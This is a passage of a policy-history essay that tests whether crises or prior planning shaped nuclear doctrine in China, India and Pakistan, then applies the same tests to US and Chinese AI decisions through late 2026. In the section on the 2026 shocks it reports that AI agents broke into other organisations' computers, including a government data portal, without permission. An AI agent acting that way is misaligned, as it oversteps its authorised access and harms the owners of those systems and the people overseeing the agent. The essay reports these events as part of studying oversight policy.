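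The other explanation is that few people were able or allowed to work on doctrine. The Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 closed the military academies, and the authorised staff of the Academy of Military Sciences, which had employed about 1,000 people, was cut to 300. Weapons scientists interpreted the leaders' general remarks and turned them into plans for missiles, while the Second Artillery only looked after the weapons. Secrecy was so strict that many Second Artillery officers could not tell their families what they did. Nobody could question Mao's or Deng's views on strategy.

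China's leaders may have said that a few missiles were enough because their country was poor and had only a few unreliable ones. Fravel and Medeiros have some evidence against this. China had enough fissile material for a larger arsenal and did not build one. When the army began to write doctrine in the 1980s, with fewer constraints, its officers kept the old ideas. A 1987 textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, describes only one kind of nuclear operation, a counterattack after an enemy's nuclear strike. But the officers had to follow Deng's ideas, so they would have written much the same book even if they disagreed with him.

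In 2015 China specialists expected the restraint to continue. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, recognised that improving American capabilities could strongly pressure China to enlarge its force. But the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* predicted only a modest expansion. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in three fields. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at least 600 in January 2025. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because independent researchers rely partly on Pentagon figures.

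The explanation closest to the old doctrine is that China needs more missiles to be sure some will survive an attack. In the late 1990s it had about 20 intercontinental missiles. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of them, two would be left, and the 44 interceptors that the United States later deployed might stop both. If China had 300 missiles and lost the same share, 30 would be left. If the United States aimed four interceptors at each, it could engage only 11, and the other 19 would get through.

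Another explanation is that China wants to discourage American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan, so that it can fight more freely with conventional weapons. Prestige may matter too. Xi Jinping also made the missile force a full service in 2015, which gave it more bureaucratic influence, and military services that have new missiles usually seek more.

The number of silos does not show which motive matters most. If the main motive is survival, growth should slow once Chinese leaders are confident they can retaliate. In 1978 Deng told a foreign visitor that China would stop building at that point. But in 1981 he also said it would have more if its opponents had more, so even his ideas set no clear limit. No single crisis obviously started the expansion.

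### India and Pakistan

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but waited until May 1998 to test again and declare itself a nuclear power. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. Gavin notes that states can gain political benefits from staying close to a bomb without deploying one, and India did roughly that for much of the time between its two rounds of tests. A handful of politicians and scientists ran the programme and largely excluded the armed forces.

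In December 1998 the Indian government appointed a National Security Advisory Board under K. Subrahmanyam, a retired official and the country's best-known civilian strategist. While the board was working, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. The fighting, near the town of Kargil, lasted from May to July 1999. India retook most of the ground but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. In August the government published the board's draft doctrine, which called for no first use, a "credible minimum" deterrent, and forces on land, at sea and in the air that could survive an attack. Little of this came from Kargil, since the prime minister had already promised no first use in 1998 and the rest was standard deterrence theory.

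The next crisis may have changed the doctrine more. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan. It moved roughly half a million troops to the border and kept them there for about ten months, but did not attack. In January 2003 a cabinet committee published the official doctrine. The committee kept the draft's main ideas but promised "massive" retaliation and extended the threat to cover nuclear attacks on Indian forces anywhere. It also reserved the option of a nuclear response to chemical or biological weapons. The reference to Indian forces anywhere looks like a lesson of 2002, when Indian troops might have entered Pakistan and come under nuclear attack there. The records are closed, so this is only an inference from the timing and the wording.

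Pakistan has never published a full doctrine, and it has refused to promise no first use because India's conventional forces are larger. In early 2002, while both countries' armies were mobilised, General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its armed forces, strangled its economy or seriously destabilised it internally.

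India's main attacking forces took about three weeks to reach the border in 2002, which gave other governments time to intervene. In 2004 the Indian army therefore proposed making quick, shallow attacks within days, before Pakistan would consider using nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it could use against Indian troops on the battlefield. India still threatened massive retaliation for even one such strike, but this may be as hard to believe as Nitze found Dulles's threat of massive retaliation. The Nasr is also dangerous because Pakistan would have to move it close to the fighting, where commanders might need permission to fire before Indian troops overran them.

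In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over the next three days both sides used aircraft, drones and conventional missiles. India hit several air bases, including one near the Pakistani army's headquarters, before a ceasefire on 10 May. These attacks were larger than India's 2019 bombing of a target inside Pakistan, and they hit more important targets. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

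The four-day conflict suggests that Pakistan's nuclear weapons do not prevent limited Indian strikes. It provides much less evidence about whether they prevent a ground invasion, which India did not attempt. Neither government announced a new nuclear doctrine in the following months, but the fighting did lead to changes in military organisation and conventional weapons. In August Pakistan created an army command for conventional rockets, apparently to be able to answer Indian missiles without nuclear weapons. A constitutional amendment in November created a commander for its strategic forces and reserved the post for the army.

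### Position instead of events or plans

In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang offers a rival to both the crisis and the planning explanations. He studied six regional powers: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. His theory uses a series of questions to explain a state's posture, by which he means its nuclear forces, the rules for using them and the arrangements for controlling them.

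1. Does the state have a powerful ally that is likely to help it? If so, it needs only a few weapons, which it can threaten to reveal or use in order to draw the ally in. Narang calls this a catalytic posture.
2. If not, does it face a neighbour whose conventional forces could overrun it? Such a state will threaten to use nuclear weapons first against an invasion, a posture he calls asymmetric escalation.
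3. If neither applies, does the government keep tight control over its armed forces? It will then prefer assured retaliation, because the weapons can stay under central control until after an attack.
4. If the government is willing to give officers more control, can it afford a large and flexible force? If it can, it may choose asymmetric escalation, as France did. A poorer state will settle for assured retaliation.

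Narang's theory explains the contrast between India and Pakistan well. India is the stronger neighbour and its civilian leaders distrust military control of the bomb, so the theory predicts that it will choose assured retaliation. In his account, Pakistan relied on American intervention in the late 1980s and turned toward first use after the United States cut off aid in 1990. The theory can explain these broad choices without a brilliant study or a particular war.

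China is harder for the theory to explain. In 1969 China had no ally and faced a stronger Soviet army on its border, which seems to call for a threat of first use. A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that China was too large and populous for the Soviet army to overrun, but this shows how much the theory depends on judging whether a threat is serious enough. Fravel and Medeiros can explain China's restraint by what Mao believed, without deciding how dangerous the Soviet army was.

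Narang's theory can explain why India chose assured retaliation, but not why it published a doctrine in 2003 rather than 1980. Crises can still matter within the theory, because they can change a state's answers to Narang's questions. India's defeat of Pakistan in 1971, for example, made Indian conventional superiority impossible to ignore.

### Who could think about it, and what they could borrow

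The gap between a first test and a recognisable doctrine ranged from less than nothing to almost thirty years.

| State | First test | Early doctrine | Who did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | NSC 162/2, 1953 | Officials and officers, with civilian analysts more important later |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Khrushchev's speech, 1960 | Professional officers |
| Britain | October 1952 | Global Strategy Paper, June 1952 | The three service chiefs |
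| China | 1964 | No first use, 1964; operational manual, mid-1980s | Party leaders and weapons scientists, later rocket officers |
| India | 1974 | Draft in 1999, official version in 2003 | A civilian-led board, then the cabinet |
| Pakistan | 1998 | No full public version | The army's nuclear planning staff |

States clearly did not need American-style civilian analysts to form a nuclear doctrine. Where others did the analysis, their aims for the weapons tended to reflect their jobs. British chiefs divided the budget among three services, Soviet officers prepared to win a war, and Chinese scientists worked on making missiles reliable.

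Freedom to debate strategy seems to explain more of the delay in developing doctrine than the number of crises does. China had nuclear confrontations with both superpowers and still produced little doctrine under Mao. Soviet officers began revising their doctrine within months of Stalin's death, without a new crisis. Open debate does not guarantee quick progress, though. India had a free press and an active group of strategists, but for 24 years its governments declined to say whether they had a nuclear force that would need a doctrine.

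Later nuclear states could borrow ideas from earlier ones, and Britain could also rely on American protection. It could plan around atomic retaliation before it had a bomb because the United States already had a bomber force. India's National Security Advisory Board used terms that Americans had worked out decades earlier, and Pakistan's case for using nuclear weapons first resembles NATO's against the larger Soviet army.

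China borrowed much less, partly because its leaders rejected the concept of deterrence. The Chinese word for it, *weishe*, suggests using overwhelming force to intimidate someone into submission, and Chinese strategists regarded that as something the superpowers did. Fravel and Medeiros report that officials were still debating in the 1980s whether China should continue to say publicly that it opposed nuclear deterrence.

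## Which route has AI strategy taken so far?

Unlike the later nuclear states, the United States and China have had no earlier power's doctrine to borrow for artificial intelligence (AI). They have had to write their strategies at about the same time, each watching the other, and neither knows much about what AI would do in a major war. Most of what they have published concerns research money, computer chips and rules for companies, which affect who gets the technology. They have published much less about how they would use it against each other, and any war plans are secret. The five tests therefore cover only the public record.

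The table lists the main decisions with the closest event that might explain each one.

| Decision | Prior plan | Closest event | Lag | What the event changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, July 2017 | Internet plan of 2015, three-year AI plan of May 2016 | AlphaGo's victory, March 2016 | 16 months | Probably urgency |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | Commission report, March 2021 | None clearly | 19 months from the report | Neither |
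| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Executive order, October 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 23 months | Urgency and some content |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive order, 23 January 2025 | DeepSeek's release, 20 January 2025 | 6 months | Mostly urgency |
| National Security Science and Technology Strategy, August 2026 | Statute of August 2022 | Intrusions by AI agents, disclosed from July 2026 | About a month | Neither |
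| US–China incident channel, 25 September 2026 | Talks on AI, May 2024 | The same intrusions | About two months | Urgency, probably some content |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | The same intrusions | Just over two months | Urgency and some content |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | None published | The same intrusions, then the accord | Under three months | Some of its agenda |
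| Justice Department task force, 13 October 2026 | Earlier task force, January 2026 | Creation of the Force | 9 days | Neither |

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game with a long history in China. In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the AlphaGo match China's "Sputnik moment", and many Western accounts repeat this.

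Some evidence supports the claim. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times in 2017 that the match had a profound effect on politicians. But China's "Internet Plus" plan of July 2015 already listed AI among its priorities. Four government bodies then issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after the match, so officials had probably started work on it before the match. The Obama White House also published two reports on AI in October 2016, which the Chinese plan resembles in places, so Chinese planners may have been responding to American policy as much as to the match.

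AlphaGo probably helped move AI from one item on a list to a national plan of its own, but it is less likely to have supplied the plan's content. A second AlphaGo victory, over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, came too late to have much influence on the plan, a long document published two months later.

### The commission and the chip controls

The Chinese plan alarmed American officials in turn. In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chairman and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, as vice-chairman. In its final report of March 2021 the commission told Congress that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Among its many recommendations, three matter most here:

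- The United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips.
- It should work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the best chipmaking machines.
- It should state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from China and Russia.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. ChatGPT was released eight weeks later, so public excitement over chatbots cannot have caused the controls. A more plausible cause is the discovery in July 2022 that SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had produced a more advanced chip than many American officials thought possible. That discovery may have added urgency, but the Commerce Department had been using similar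 restrictions against one Chinese company, Huawei, since 2019, and the commission's report was already more than a year old.

The third test is whether decision-makers used the analysis, and the public evidence on this is unusually good. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a conference held by an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was responding to a standard like the commission's and went beyond it. The Commerce Department also went further than the commission on AI chips. The commission had mainly proposed restricting their use for purposes such as mass surveillance, while the department restricted their sale to China as a whole.

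People also moved from research institutes into government, as they had under McNamara. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, had founded a research centre at Georgetown University that studied where China's chip industry depended on foreign machines. He joined the White House staff in 2021, as did Saif Khan, who had written much of that research. Matheny left in July 2022 to run RAND. The staff papers on the export controls are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much these analysts shaped the policy or merely justified decisions already made.

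Critics objected to the commission's members as well as its plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued to make the commission open its records and meetings, and won. Schmidt and several other members had close ties to technology companies that stood to gain from more government spending on AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had a commercial interest in opposing the chip controls. In May 2025 he called them a failure, saying they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

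### Presidential deadlines and DeepSeek

Biden issued his main executive order on AI in October 2023, about eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It gave officials 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI and national security. They missed the deadline by about three months, and Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. In it, he told agencies to adopt AI faster and made the government's new AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that agreed to have their models tested before release.

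ChatGPT seems to have affected the content of this policy. In 2021 the commission wrote little about testing companies' general-purpose models before public release, and the AI Safety Institute did not exist until late 2023. Other parts of the policy predate ChatGPT. A framework issued with the memorandum barred agencies from using AI in ways that would remove humans from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. Its wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, which had followed the commission's recommendation.

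Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, at Camp David before he signed the 2023 order. Reed said the film gave the president more to worry about. Officials were already working on the policy by then, as they had been when Reagan watched *WarGames*.

Donald Trump's return to office changed AI policy more than any film or chatbot had. He revoked Biden's order on his first day back, 20 January 2025. That same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and apparently cost much less to develop. On 23 January Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. On 27 January DeepSeek's success alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to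 then. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call".

Trump ordered the AI Action Plan in January, four days before DeepSeek caused panic in Washington, so the panic did not prompt the order. His advisers published the plan on 23 July, one day after the deadline. They proposed more than 90 actions to reduce regulation, speed up the construction of data centres, export American AI to allies and enforce the chip controls more strictly.

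DeepSeek may have influenced one section of the plan, which encouraged American companies to release open-weight models that, like R1, anyone can download and run. But a paper from a Commerce Department agency had already recommended in July 2024 that the government monitor such models and not restrict them yet. A coalition of labour, consumer and other groups thought the administration had written the whole plan for the technology companies, and published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the same week.

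Both sides in the debate over chip controls claimed DeepSeek as evidence. Opponents said the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had caught up anyway. Supporters pointed out that DeepSeek had used chips Nvidia designed to stay just inside the 2022 limits, a gap Washington closed in 2023. They also noted that DeepSeek's founder had named the shortage of chips as his main problem. The US administration then tightened the rules in April 2025, relaxed them in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200. The DeepSeek shock alone can hardly explain both the tightening and the loosening.

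### A strategy required by law

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 required the White House to produce a science and technology strategy after each new national security strategy. The Trump administration published its science and technology strategy in August 2026, about eight months after the national security strategy it was meant to support. This was only weeks after the first reports of unauthorised intrusions by AI agents, but Congress had required such a document four years earlier.

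The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) aims for American technology that is focused, resilient, agile and secure. It prioritizes three areas for military power: undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. It seeks "clear technological superiority" in the first two but only "competitive advantage" in AI, perhaps because officials consider a large lead harder to keep in a field that moves so fast. It also acknowledges significant uncertainty about how and when some rapidly changing technologies will affect national security.

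This is closer to a list of priorities than to a theory of how AI would make the country safer. Officials put AI beside submarines and missile defence and want more of all of them. The armed services have treated AI in roughly the same way. The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 as a way to pick out objects in drone video, a job that analysts were already doing by eye. In July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the department placed an $821 million order for work on a platform to bring its data together. The routines of a large military organisation probably explain more of this than a crisis or a grand design does.

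### The shocks of 2026

In April 2026, reports that new AI models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws caused alarm. The White House had published its national cyber strategy a month earlier, so the reports cannot have shaped it, and their later influence is difficult to trace. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of the risks to cybersecurity and national security. Agencies often compete over who does such testing after a scare.

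From July, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers without permission. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. These intrusions had more visible consequences. By early October the administration had agreed with China on an incident channel, signed an accord with six companies and announced a task force.

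Trump signed the accord at the White House on 29 September with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, set up internal teams for this, hire independent auditors and have an independent committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

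On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders also include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force reportedly has 120 days to write a report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, which would make it due in February 2027 whether the count starts with the announcement or with the group's first work in mid-October. The White House released few details, so most of what is known comes from press reports of the Force's charter.

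The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to The National Law Review, the task force will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI, and prosecutors may have to notify it before they open a case or bring charges. The article predicts that this will slow investigations, although the memorandum does not seem to require the task force's approval.

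### The five tests in autumn 2026

Most of the ideas existed before the intrusions. In July 2023 seven companies, four of which also signed the 2026 accord, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. The accord's combination of internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee also looks much like the financial reporting rules that Congress imposed on American companies in 2002. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. He has pointed to its methods, and the Federal Reserve's, as models for governing AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

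The most striking older idea to resurface is mandatory reporting by AI companies, which the administration had itself abolished. Under its reported charter, the Force is to consider whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, had used emergency powers over industry to make companies report on their most powerful models, including how they protected them and the results of safety tests. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The Justice Department task force of January 2026, which the Force absorbs, was set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The intrusions seem to have led the administration to reconsider a question it had treated as closed.

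On the second test, a lag of two to three months is short, and the steps taken (a voluntary accord, a dialogue and a committee) required no new law and very little money. The chip controls took much longer to prepare, but they imposed real costs on powerful companies.

There is little sign so far that officials used any particular study. The administration also worked in an unusual order, obtaining the companies' promises in September 2026 and asking for the study in October. In 1969, by contrast, Nixon's officials studied biological weapons for about six months before he decided what to do with them. In a post quoted by Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump presented the Force as the next step after the accord. On a sympathetic reading, the accord is a stopgap until the report is ready. But the administration may have already decided against regulation, which would leave the Force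 little room to recommend it.

The fourth test, on content, gives a mixed result. On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they agreed to have minimum standards for their controls and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a further commitment to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This describes the summer's intrusions almost exactly, and is the best evidence that the intrusions changed what the companies promised as well as how soon. The Force also took up the subject early. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force told AI laboratories to report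 incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The Justice Department's memorandum shows less influence of this kind. It mostly covers foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI, all of them usual concerns of the department. Its plan for prosecuting people does not easily cover an AI agent that breaks into a computer without anyone's instructions.

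One decision changed only the vocabulary. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, but the order applies the term to all AI. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov reports that the office's programmes and contracts continued unchanged. Laird's "strategic sufficiency" of 1971 was also only a change of vocabulary.

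The last test is whether these steps would have happened without the intrusions. The accord seems the least likely to have happened anyway, at least in September 2026. The administration had spent twenty months removing requirements on AI companies, and it had no obvious reason to gather their chief executives to promise audits if nothing had gone wrong. The strategy required by statute would have appeared anyway, and the new vocabulary almost certainly would have too.

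Critics accept that the events mattered but doubt the value of the response. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, said the Force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity, as Hindustan Times reports. The administration replies that falling behind China is the greater danger. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and the administration said that too much regulation could make the country less competitive against China, as Financial Express reports.

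### Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two men met, and that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

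The dialogue also had a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks about AI, and officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024. The intrusions gave the two governments a more specific problem to discuss. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese systems was not a deliberate attack. The 1963 hotline followed a crisis in which slow messages had hampered both leaders, whereas the United States and China agreed on a channel in 2026 after accidents that had not set them against each other.

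They left most of the details open. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked what would count as an incident (a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash) and who would answer at each end. Experience with other channels is discouraging. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication more generally, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

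Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included Bessent's version. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

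This idea dates back to at least 2012, when a Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons. The commission proposed an international commitment on nuclear weapons in 2021, and Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them. Bessent described a much broader commitment, which would cover all major military action. It is also weaker, because neither government has published a text that the other could hold it to. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is "involved" in each decision without really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on the machine under the pressure of war. He also said there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start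 or escalate a war, and that analysts should develop them before a disaster.

The November understanding had no obvious trigger of its own. The leaders had planned in September to return to the subject, and they did.

### After the elections

The congressional elections of 3 November had no visible effect on these decisions. The Justice Department announced its task force two days later, but the memorandum had been issued three weeks before the announcement. The December meeting with the companies carried on with the accord as Trump had signed it. At the Shenzhen summit he repeated that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said that AI had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

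An election would be more likely to affect legislation, since a lasting duty to report incidents would probably need an act of Congress. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of much more capable systems. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and said this could not wait until 2027. The new Congress meets in January 2027, a few weeks before the Force's report is due.

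## Are the conditions that shaped nuclear strategy present for AI?

Most of Washington's and Beijing's decisions about AI concern the technology as it is now. A small group of researchers is trying to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly defined as an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Many of them start from the history of nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which is trying to build AGI, thinks the closest historical parallel may be the first years of the Cold War.

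Nuclear strategists had some advantages. They had seventeen years between Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Governments owned the technology, and few of them had it. Scientists could measure what the weapons did, and the United States and the Soviet Union became better at counting each other's forces.

### Time, owners and numbers

When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, Brodie's essay on retaliation was sixteen years old and RAND's air base study was eight. Nobody knows whether AI strategists will have as long. The papers collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contain very different forecasts. The political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost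 every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that armed forces would need more than a few years after that to absorb it.

Kreps's dates would leave about as much time as the nuclear strategists had, and Brundage's would leave about a year. Brundage also expected AI to transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025. The alarm over models that find software flaws came in April 2026, so that prediction was probably only a few months early. Even the slower estimates leave little time by the standards of military planning, because the United States is buying submarines, fighters and missiles it expects to use until late this century.

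Governments do not own AI as they owned the bomb. In 1950 Truman could decide whether anyone in the United States would work seriously on a hydrogen bomb, but companies now decide when to train a new AI model. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) lists the heads of these companies among the leaders of the AI race, alongside the American president and Xi Jinping. Competition between companies can also weaken precautions. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if others did. But even with public ownership, Eisenhower did not have close control over Strategic Air Command's targets, and a government that owns no AI company can still restrict chip sales.

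Nuclear planners could calculate roughly how much of a city one bomb would destroy. AI has no comparable unit of military power, because the same model may be used to write software, search for new drugs or pick out targets, and its military value depends on what an armed force does with it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI widely rather than a sprint to AGI. If that is right, comparing the best American and Chinese models is a poor way to judge which country is ahead.

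Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Similarly, few companies can train the most advanced AI models, but a trained model is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A thief does not need the data centre that produced the model, and some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download.

AI capabilities are also harder to count than nuclear weapons because, as Kreps points out, progress in AI is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. Brundage is more hopeful, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips and large data centres use a great deal of power. Inspectors could try to account for what most of the chips were doing, and so limit the "dark compute" left unaccounted for.

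If inspectors accounted for 95 percent of the one million advanced chips in a hypothetical country, they would miss 50,000. If better methods halved the number of chips needed for a given task every year, after three years those 50,000 could do what 400,000 could do at the start. Brundage acknowledges that better algorithms make chip counts an incomplete guide.

For most of the seventeen years, nuclear strategists could not count missiles well either, as the missile gap showed. The United States corrected its estimates with satellites, which it could use without Soviet permission, but checking what a chip is computing would probably require the owner's cooperation.

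### What researchers borrow from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and followed up their reference lists. She kept works that dealt mainly with AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, but left out those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. These criteria were likely to exclude writers who concluded only that the analogy was misleading, so the sample probably makes the analogy look more useful than the wider debate would. Hatz discusses several such critics separately.

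Some of the 43 works concern the years when scientists could foresee the bomb but had not built it. Toby Ord, a philosopher, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until they are close to powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and leave little time for it. Other researchers borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, or compare chips to uranium and propose controlling their supply. Many want an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A newer group draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations, including rules on reporting accidents and on who pays for the damage.

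The idea of an "IAEA for AI" has drawn a lot of criticism, partly because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Even chips are harder to detect, because they are not radioactive. Critics also point out that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. That contrast is easy to overstate, since Baruch's plan for international control failed despite the shared alarm.

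Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons might be hard to share for the same reason.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable. The first two points are convincing. The third is weaker, because the Baruch Plan shows that a government can offer to give up its most powerful weapon, but not that another government will accept the terms.

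The analogy can also become impossible to refute if analysts treat similarities as grounds for borrowing a policy and differences as lessons. Each proposal therefore needs reasons that do not depend on the analogy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Probably the best-known attempt to plan ahead is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI by itself, its rivals would sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or in the extreme case by striking data centres. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading powers. As Hatz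 explains, the strategy would also use AI to make the United States more competitive and try to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors.

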